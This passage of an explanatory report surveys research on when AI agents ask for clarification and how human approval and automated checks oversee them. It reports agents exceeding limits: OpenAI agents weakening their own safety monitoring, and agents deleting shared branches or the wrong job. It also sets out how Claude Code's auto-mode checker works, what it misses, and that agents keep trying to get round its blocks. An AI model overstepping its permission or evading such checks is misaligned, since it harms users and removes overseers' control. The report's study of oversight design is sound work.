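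Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in an average of 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the other three harnesses, the averages ranged from 8.5% to 10.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the rate of asking varies more between harnesses than between models. That conclusion depends heavily on NullClaw, since the other three differed by only about 2 percentage points. Still, both studies show that a developer can't predict from the model alone how often an agent will ask.

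Nobody answered these agents' questions either, so AM-Bench estimated how much answers would have helped. It replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
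|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

These estimates are generous because they assume that one question would have restored all the missing information. Even so, answers would hardly have helped when the missing information was a constraint. Agents finished the work as often as with full instructions, but they almost always broke the unstated rule and rarely asked whether anything was off limits.

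It isn't clear that they should have asked. In one task, an agent had to find times for a meeting, and the full instructions barred it from opening protected profiles and validation files. The other version dropped this rule, told the agent to use any such material that seemed useful, and removed any mention of private content from the files' descriptions. A careful person might well have opened them too. An agent can notice that it hasn't been told the goal, because it doesn't know what to produce, but it may be unable to notice that a prohibition is missing. Zhao and colleagues' proof applies here, since an agent can't respond to a difference it can't observe.

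### What planted gaps and scripted answers leave out

The ask_human tool answers immediately and correctly, however many questions it gets. People are slower and, as in Xu and colleagues' study, often wrong. An agent that does well with the tool might therefore do worse with people, because it trusts a careless answer or stops working while it waits for a reply.

In other ways, a person would be more helpful than the tool. If an agent asked what the manager meant by both "old" and "clear out", the manager would explain both, whereas the tool would answer at most one. A colleague could also respond to a broad question by pointing out what the agent had overlooked. In a check against human judges, the tool recognised 91% of the questions they considered relevant, so it rejects some good ones. Some of the questions that lowered the agents' precision would have been useful in an office.

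Each planted gap also has one correct answer, known in advance. Real users may not have decided what they want, or may find out only when they see a first attempt. A good question might then be one that helps them decide, which can't be tested with a stored answer.

Planted gaps are also probably much more common than gaps in ordinary work, which raises measured precision. Suppose an agent asks about every gap and also asks one needless question per task. If every task has four gaps, 80% of its questions are relevant. If only one task in ten has a gap, and that task has just one, the agent asks 11 questions over ten tasks and only one is relevant, a precision of 9%. An agent that scores well on HiL-Bench could therefore ask mostly needless questions at a company that writes clear instructions.

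According to Scale Labs, the agents were also told that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask about anything they couldn't resolve themselves. An agent without such instructions might ask less. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code, Codex and the coding tool Cursor all give agents ways to ask, so most developers who want their agents to ask more don't have to build a tool for this.

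### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more favourable impression. It examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

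A separate analysis sorted the reasons why Claude stopped. Claude itself did the sorting, and the most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

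Approval may account for so few of these stops because Claude Code's default settings already make users approve each action.

Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop. More experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Users also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had changed the requirements (5%).

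Anthropic takes Claude's extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the numbers.

These findings don't contradict the poor test results, because an agent can ask often and still miss many gaps. The table below uses invented numbers for an agent that takes 1,000 turns on simple tasks and 1,000 on complex ones.

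| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a gap the agent should ask about | 50 | 200 |
| Gaps it asks about | 15 | 60 |
| Needless questions | 30 | 60 |
| Turns with a question | 4.5% | 12% |
| Gaps it misses | 70% | 70% |

This agent asks nearly three times as often on complex tasks because they have more gaps, but it is no better at noticing gaps there than on simpler tasks. Similarly, on the HiL-Bench software repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 asked more questions than there were gaps but still missed about two-thirds of the gaps.

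The tests and the field data also count different things. More than a third of Claude's stops in the field offered a choice between approaches. Users may find such a choice helpful, but the ask_human tool would reject it unless it targeted one of the planted gaps. HiL-Bench also leaves out every gap that an agent could fill with a sensible guess. Many gaps in everyday work are probably like that, and an agent is often right not to ask about them.

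Interruptions give a rough idea of what Claude missed in real use. If new and experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, people interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in roughly 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. Some of these corrections must have fixed plain errors that no question would have prevented. But users can't interrupt a wrong guess they haven't noticed, and Ji and colleagues found that such guesses often leave no visible error.

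Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude may have asked better questions or needed fewer answers. Anthropic counted only the times Claude stopped to ask or was interrupted. To find out how often an agent fails to ask when it should in real work, researchers would have to examine the turns in which neither happened.

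## Can agents be trained to ask at the right moments?

Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final result, an agent that makes a lucky guess scores as high as one that asks a well-placed question.

### When only the result counts

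Suppose the shop's agent trains on many requests to clear out old customers. It scores 1 if it deletes the right records and 0 otherwise. As before, in 60% of requests "old" means customers who have stopped ordering, and in the other 40% it means something else. An agent that always guesses the first meaning averages 0.6, while one that always asks averages 1. Training should therefore teach the agent to ask, but the opportunity may rarely arise.

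A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), runs the agent several times on the same task and reinforces its behaviour in the runs that score above the group's average. Suppose there are five runs per task, and the agent asks in 2% of runs and otherwise guesses. In 60% of tasks the guess is right, so every run scores 1 and there is nothing to reinforce. In the other 40%, a run in which the agent asks would score above average, but there is only about a 10% chance that it asks in any of the five runs. The agent therefore learns to ask from only about 4% of tasks.

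If nobody answers questions during training, the agent learns to guess rather than ask. A run that stops to ask scores 0, while a guess earns a score of 1 on 60% of tasks. Training on tasks with complete instructions doesn't reward asking either, and it discourages asking if each question uses up one of a limited number of steps.

*SpeakRL* (2025) says it is uncertain whether simple rewards for results can teach agents to ask useful questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested such a reward by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous, for example because they gave no year for the amount requested. The model never asked for clarification before reinforcement learning.

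They then tried two extra rewards. The ambiguity reward added 0.3 points if the model asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and deducted 0.3 if it failed to ask or if it asked when the question was clear. The information reward measured how much the user's reply raised the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigned to the correct answer. "Which period are you asking about?" scores higher than "Could you provide more context?", which may only lead the user to repeat the question.

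| Reward | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| With the information reward | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| With the ambiguity reward | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When rewarded only for its final answer, the model asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions. Using both extra rewards produced the best answers, but also many unnecessary requests for clarification. Out of 1,000 questions, the fully trained model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its requests would be unnecessary. It asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, about 5.6% and 9.4% of the time.

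### Rewarding questions that find a gap

Trinh and colleagues trained an agent built on Qwen3 32B, an open model, using HiL-Bench, their set of tasks with planted gaps. They trained it separately on software repairs and database queries, with 120 tasks of each kind for training and 30 for testing.

Ask-F1 gives an agent a single score for a whole task, balancing the relevance of its questions against the share of gaps it resolves. An agent can learn little from that score about which of its questions were good, so Trinh and colleagues split the measure into smaller rewards. A question about a planted gap earned 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the agent also earned points equal to the fraction of gaps it had found, with 1 point for finding them all.

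These numbers imply an ask threshold. In a task with four gaps, finding one more adds 0.3 + 0.25, or 0.55 points. If a question has a probability p of finding a new gap, asking it raises the expected reward when:

0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0

This is true whenever p is above about 15%, so an agent could ask five useless questions for every useful one and still gain. Asking that often may be reasonable when missing one gap in the instructions ruins the task, as in HiL-Bench, but it would annoy a manager who usually gives complete ones.

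After training, the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and solved more of the test tasks in both domains. Training on database queries also improved its results on software repairs, and vice versa, though by less. The reward didn't depend on solving the task, so the higher success rate indicates that the model used the answers to its questions and wasn't just collecting points for asking. But with 30 test tasks in each domain, a single task changes the success rate by more than 3 percentage points.

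Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning habits that work only for one kind of task. The transfer between domains supports this. But every task had at least three gaps in its instructions, so the model could have learned that there is always something to ask, which would also transfer. That alone wouldn't explain why it got better at choosing relevant questions. Testing it on complete instructions would show how often it now asks unnecessarily.

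Training can also reduce the number of questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a small model trained to write clarifying questions for an agent. The reward was higher for asking nothing than for asking a question that only added distracting information. After training, the agent used the small model 1.3 times per task instead of 4.2. The share of tasks it completed rose slightly, from 16.5% to 18.3% in a simulated shop and from 13.3% to 17.3% at a simulated airline.

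However, the number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether they are useful. One method in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) scored 0.486, compared with 0.584 for an agent that never asked. Most of the method's questions offered to add an item to the cart or to help with something else, rather than seeking clarification.

### Rewarding questions for what they change

An agent that succeeds after asking a question might have succeeded without asking. CLEAT (Huang et al., October 2026) therefore trains agents on the measure of a question's value described earlier, which compares their results with and without the question. Each comparison typically uses five runs. The agent continues alone in two, asks a promising question first in two others, and asks a different question in the fifth.

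In the shop example, if the manager meant customers who have stopped ordering, the agent scores 1 whether it guesses or asks, so the question is worth 0. Otherwise, the question is worth 1. Over many such requests, its average value is 0.4, which is how much asking improves the average score over guessing. CLEAT also inserts the questions itself, so training doesn't depend on the agent asking one by chance.

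These comparisons train both the agent and a small predictor attached to it. The agent learns to choose useful questions and act on the answers. The predictor learns to estimate the value of each possible question from the conversation so far. When the agent is in use, it asks the question with the highest estimated value if that value is above zero.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on tasks including travel planning, customer service and requests with missing details.

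| Training | Correctly judged whether to ask | Missing details recovered | Travel planning score | Airline service tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 54.3% | 26.7% | 23.8% |
| Rewards for results only | 66.1% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 24.3% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 77.5% | 63.2% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 35.0% |

Rewarding only results made the model much better at planning travel but hardly changed its judgment of when to ask. With CLEAT, it asked questions on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 83.95%, so it must have done worse on the complete instructions, asking needlessly on more than 16% of them. One possible reason is that CLEAT doesn't penalise questions unless a test specifically requires it. The predictor then recommends any question with even a slight predicted benefit. A developer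 could correct this by subtracting a penalty for the user's time.

The results also support the earlier point that an informative answer isn't always useful. When Huang and colleagues chose which questions to try in training by how much the answers would reveal about the user, the agent completed 23.3% of the airline tasks, compared with 26.7% when they chose questions without that guidance.

Training also made the agent better at using answers. In one travel task, the user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane." The untrained model copied this indirect answer into a search, which failed, while the trained model used it to choose suitable flights. The predictor has to be updated as the agent's use of answers changes. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating it while the agent kept learning, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

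Part of CLEAT's benefit comes from the predictor rather than the agent's own judgment. Without the predictor, the trained agent still scored 59.5% on travel planning but completed only 28.9% of the airline tasks. The predictor also chooses from a list of at most six missing details, so it can't suggest asking about anything else.

It isn't clear how much CLEAT would help a stronger model. On one test of requests with missing information, CLEAT outperformed rewarding results alone by 8.7 percentage points with the 4B model and by 2.1 points with an 8B model.

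### Scoring confidence against the outcome

Developers can train an agent to predict whether it will succeed and use that prediction to decide when it should ask, instead of rewarding questions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated its chance of eventually completing the task. After each attempt, training compared all of these estimates with the outcome.

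Let c be the confidence the agent states, and let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reward for that estimate is:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

An agent that says 90% and succeeds earns 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. If it says 90% and fails, it earns 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Now suppose its true chance of success is p. It earns 1 − (c − 1)² with probability p and 1 − c² otherwise, and the average works out as:

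expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent controls c, and the only term that contains c is smallest when c equals p, so the agent gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of success. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and this one is the Brier score turned into a reward. The table shows the expected reward for an agent with a 20% chance of success.

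| Confidence it states | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.35 |

An agent could earn a perfect score for its predictions by failing every task and always predicting a 0% chance of success, so the training also rewards completing tasks. Hathidara's agent completed roughly one in five tasks both before and after training.

Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, each with a small extra term to spread out the agent's confidence estimates. All four reduced the average gap between confidence and success rate, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of this improvement probably came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that estimated 6% at every step would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but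 as useless for choosing when to ask as Agent A, which gave every script 75%.

The agent also got better at telling success from failure, as measured by AUROC, which rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps. Training it only to state its confidence in the right format gave an AUROC of 0.71. The improvement came from recognising which tasks it would fail, often from the first step. It didn't get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though it did in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, during the first few steps.

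An early warning is useful because answers usually help most near the start of a task. But an agent that can't tell when its current attempt is going wrong won't know to ask for help later. The improvement also made little difference to choosing which tasks to hand to a person. If a person had taken over the half of the tasks the agent was least confident about, the agent would have completed about 35 to 36% of the rest after training, compared with 36% before.

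Hathidara's agent had nobody to ask, so the experiment couldn't show whether better confidence would have led to better questions. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) found that having agents state their beliefs didn't stop them from answering too early. In all nine comparisons, rewarding agents for their stated beliefs worked better than rewarding them for results, by an average of 18.1%. Feedback training in people has had similarly mixed results. Engeler and Gilbert's training improved confidence but not the use of reminders, while Ngai and Gilbert's probably improved both somewhat.

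A developer can have the software stop the agent whenever its estimated confidence falls below a threshold, rather than relying on the agent to act on that estimate itself. But a low estimate doesn't show whether the agent needs to clarify the request or get help with the work.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report these two kinds of doubt separately, using written instructions and no training. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 if it allows only one interpretation to 1 if critical details are missing. If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. Otherwise it acts, and separately states its confidence in the action. The shop's agent could then report that it is sure of its script but doesn't know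 what "old" means.

Matsnev tested five models on household and shopping tasks, half of which had details removed. For example, an agent might be told to "put a mug somewhere." If it asked about a vague task, it received the full instruction. For the household tasks, the table compares the method with one that asks agents for a single confidence score.

| Model | Asked about vague tasks, one score | Asked about vague tasks, two scores | Tasks completed, one score | Tasks completed, two scores |
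|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26% | 48% | 36% | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | 5% | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 73% | 27% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30% | 74% | 24% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 23% |

Four of the five models asked about far more of the vague tasks. The average F1 for asking, which combines precision and recall like Ask-F1, rose by 73%. The fifth model, DeepSeek V3.2, already asked about most vague tasks and gained almost nothing, while its success rate fell by more than half. Its precision and recall suggest that it also asked about roughly two-thirds of the complete tasks.

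Separate scores don't help if a model doesn't detect that anything is missing. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 still asked about only 10.5% of the vague requests. All the models remained overconfident in their actions.

Across all the models and tests, including some without vague requests, agents completed 27.0% of tasks with two scores and 28.6% with one. Matsnev suggests agents spent effort debating whether the request was complete instead of doing the work. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but Matsnev did find failed attempts with long explanations of the request and only brief reasoning about the action.

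Matsnev argues that developers should train models to distinguish when to ask from when to act alone, so that this decision doesn't compete with the task for the model's attention. Suri and colleagues have taken a step in this direction with a method that scores questions by how much they would raise the chance of a correct tool call. According to Matsnev, training raised a small model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%.

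### From simulated users to real ones

Agents may also learn habits that work only with the simulated users they train with. Trinh and colleagues' tool rejects broad questions, so an agent trained with it could learn to ask a series of narrow questions even when a person would prefer one broad one. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same language model played the user and graded some of the results in both training and testing, so an agent could score better partly by learning what kinds of questions that model answers well.

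Li and colleagues got similar results when they replaced GPT-4o with a smaller model as the simulated user, so their agent probably hadn't just learned GPT-4o's habits. But both simulated users were cooperative and had access to the user's goal. An agent trained with such users never learns that a person may be busy, answer carelessly or not have decided yet. None of these three experiments tested the trained agents with real people. Training CLEAT with real people would also be hard, because it has to return to the same point in a conversation several times.

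Anthropic trains its deployed model, Claude, on ambiguous scenarios and reinforces its choice to pause instead of making an assumption. In the document that sets out the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, Anthropic also favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. The company wants Claude to research what it can find out for itself and to ask about preferences or intentions that only the user can settle. It acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question would lose most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

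Anthropic cites the fact that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks as a sign that the training had an effect, but an agent without this training might also ask more when a task has more gaps. Anthropic doesn't compare Claude with a version that lacked the training, or report how many of Claude's pauses were needless. It could separate the effect of the training from that of harder tasks by giving both versions the same mix of complete and incomplete requests.

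## Which actions need human approval, and how well does approval work?

Training may make an agent better at noticing when it should ask, but it can't give the agent permission to act. Developers can also set up the harness to hold certain actions until a person approves them, however confident the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats this as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. Developers still have to choose which actions need approval, and approval only protects people if they look at what they are approving.

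### The case for fixed rules

An agent doesn't have permission just because it is confident a person would agree, and it can misjudge what it is allowed to do even when it knows how to do it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had made this mistake by interpreting routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

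A fixed rule also works when an agent misjudges itself, because the agent has to wait for approval however confident it is. An agent that asks only when it has doubts is least likely to ask when it is most overconfident, and the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' tests were often overconfident.

The third argument is that some harm can't be undone. In the off-switch example, a bad deletion lost 30 points and a request lost 1, so the agent should have acted alone only if it was more than about 97% sure. If a bad deletion lost 10,000 points, the agent would have to be more than 99.99% sure. Even if its confidence was accurate, an agent that was 99.99% sure would fail about once in 10,000 cases, so developers would need records of far more than 10,000 similar actions to check that accuracy. They can't safely collect those records by letting the agent make irreversible mistakes.

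### The case for discretion

According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Claude Code could at first read files in its own folder freely but needed approval before changing any code or system. Most changes are harmless, though. Suppose one in 500 of an agent's commands would lose 30 points, and each approval request loses 1 point. Asking about all 500 would lose 500 points to prevent a single loss of 30.

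In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permission, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time.

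Other users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

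Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had bypassed approvals at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approvals bypassed. Requiring approval for every change may therefore protect people less than a narrower rule they leave on.

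### Reversibility, reach and authority

A narrower rule has to specify which actions need approval. Developers' published policies mostly base this on whether an action can be undone, how far its effects reach, and whether the user has authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the most detailed of these policies. In auto mode, a separate model, rather than a person, checks the agent's riskier actions against more than twenty rules about what to block.

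The agent can edit files inside its project without any check because programmers keep earlier versions of these files, so they can review a bad edit and undo it. But whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. A command that resets a project to an earlier version destroys any unsaved work but is otherwise harmless. Anthropic now tells the checking model whether there is unsaved work before such a command runs.

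Reading can be harder to undo than writing. A deleted file may be in a backup, but nobody can take back a password that an agent has read and passed on. Of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Yet 62% would never let an agent access sensitive data, while only 23% would never let it delete anything.

An action's reach is who and what it can affect. By default, auto mode trusts only the project the agent is working on. It blocks the agent from sending data to a service the user never mentioned, changing a live system, or stopping a job that someone else may have started. The same command can be routine or harmful depending on where it sends its output, so the checking model also considers whether the destination is public or private.

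Under Anthropic's rule, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted copies of the code on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. Auto mode would block both actions.

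OpenAI (2025) leaves more to the model's judgment in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate." OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

The shop's agent shows why developers need all three tests.

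| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Whom it can affect | Has the manager authorised it? | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the lapsed customers | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Yes, as part of the request | Go ahead |
| Delete a temporary table the agent made | No | Nobody | Yes, as part of the request | Go ahead |
| Delete 18,000 customers from the live database | Only from a backup, losing newer orders | Customers, accountants | Only if the manager approved this deletion | Ask |
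| Send the customer list to an outside service | No | Customers | No | Ask or block |

A reasonable rule is to require approval for actions that are hard to undo and affect anything beyond the agent's own work, unless the person has already approved that specific action. If the agent considered only reversibility, it would ask about its own temporary table. If it considered only reach, it would ask again about a deletion that the manager had just approved. If it considered only authority, it could run a destructive command as soon as it found something in the conversation that looked like consent.

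No single list will suit everyone, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. About two-thirds of the developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code.

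One response is to let users write their own rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In the second, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

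The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. It then blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those helped by the model. People in the third group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, so an "ask" rule protects people only if they refuse the unwanted actions. For private data, "never" would have stopped every unwanted action without blocking a useful one, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The participants couldn't have known this in advance, and nothing real was at risk.

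### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic measured this in a study published in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

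The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command the other missed, which is enough to calculate how often both or neither stopped it.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
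| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more requests. Some of the drop may instead be because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have expected a dangerous one.

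The study has important limits. Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose database was at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of them, so the 89% means little without the rate at which auto mode blocks harmless actions.

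In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's individual requests. That rate could reflect careless clicking or careful review of requests that were nearly all harmless. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and a model judged how serious the harm was.

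Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that people often approve actions without looking closely, though not always as often as the testers did. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had used agents.

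In Yan's experiment, however, people who decided on every action stopped 60% of the unwanted ones. They made only 18 decisions, read plain descriptions such as "Read recent bank transactions," and saw an unwanted action more than a third of the time. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most, but people can clearly catch more than 13.6% in some conditions.

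### What a weak reviewer is worth

In the off-switch example, a deletion had an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 30. Asking first raised the expected score by 6 points because the manager stopped every bad deletion.

Now suppose that the reviewer approves every good action but catches only a share d of the bad ones. Asking is then worth:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 30 = 2 + 6d

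Acting at once is worth 2, so the gain from asking is 6d, which is proportional to the share of bad actions the reviewer catches.

| Reviewer | Bad actions caught | Gain from asking | Gain if the request costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Auto mode | 89% | 5.3 | – |
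| Perfect judge | 100% | 6.0 | 5.0 |

If each request carries a 1-point penalty, a reviewer has to catch at least one bad action in six for asking to be worthwhile. The average tester caught fewer. The last column leaves out auto mode because its check doesn't take a person's time.

Relying on a weak reviewer can also do harm. Suppose the agent thinks a deletion is only 50% likely to be good. On its own, it should do nothing, which is worth 0 points. With a perfect reviewer, it should propose the deletion, which is worth 5 points. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad actions, proposing it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.864 × 30, or about −8 points. An agent that proposes doubtful actions because it expects a person to stop the bad ones could therefore do more damage than one that has nobody to ask and leaves the records alone.

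Judging approval by these figures assumes that only the outcome matters. A manager who clicks "yes" without reading has still formally given permission, and the shop can hold the manager responsible, but the request has hardly made the customers' records any safer.

### Fewer requests, or larger ones

If people pay less attention with each request, asking less often could make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, without testing it on human participants. In the model, the safest policy is to send the reviewer only some of the risky actions.

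Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a dangerous command comes late in a long session. If the agent has asked about everything, the user has already seen more than 50 requests and has a 5% chance of catching it. Suppose instead that the agent asks only about commands that a rule flags as the riskiest, and the rule misses 40% of the dangerous ones. If the user is still as attentive as the testers were early on, the chance of catching the command is 0.6 × 17%, or about 10%. If the number of requests is what makes users less attentive, the selective rule catches about twice as many dangerous commands but still misses about nine out of ten.

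Another way to ask less often is to request approval for a whole plan instead of each step. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can review and edit the plan before the agent does anything. Anthropic says people tend to want to judge the overall strategy instead of individual steps. In real use, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests.

This difference could arise even if people read plans no more carefully, because a plan contains more that a person might object to. If a plan included 16 separate choices and a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans without paying any extra attention. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Anthropic's testers saw dangerous commands only in individual requests, so their results don't measure how many they would have caught in a plan.

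A plan also can't mention problems that the agent hasn't found yet. The manager might approve a plan to delete lapsed customers before the agent discovers that some of them share an address row with active customers. Approval should therefore cover only what the plan describes, and the agent should ask again before doing anything else. Many developers seem to want this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

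### Automated checks that escalate to a person

Auto mode reduces the number of approval requests by having a model check each risky action first. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to allow an action. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those.

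Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but the full system let through 17% of the 52 dangerous actions, or about nine. In the off-switch example, blocking good actions would reduce auto mode's gain by less than 1 point at a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and by a negligible amount at 0.4%.

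When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness goes back to manual approval, so a person reviews the actions of an agent that keeps trying to get around the rules.

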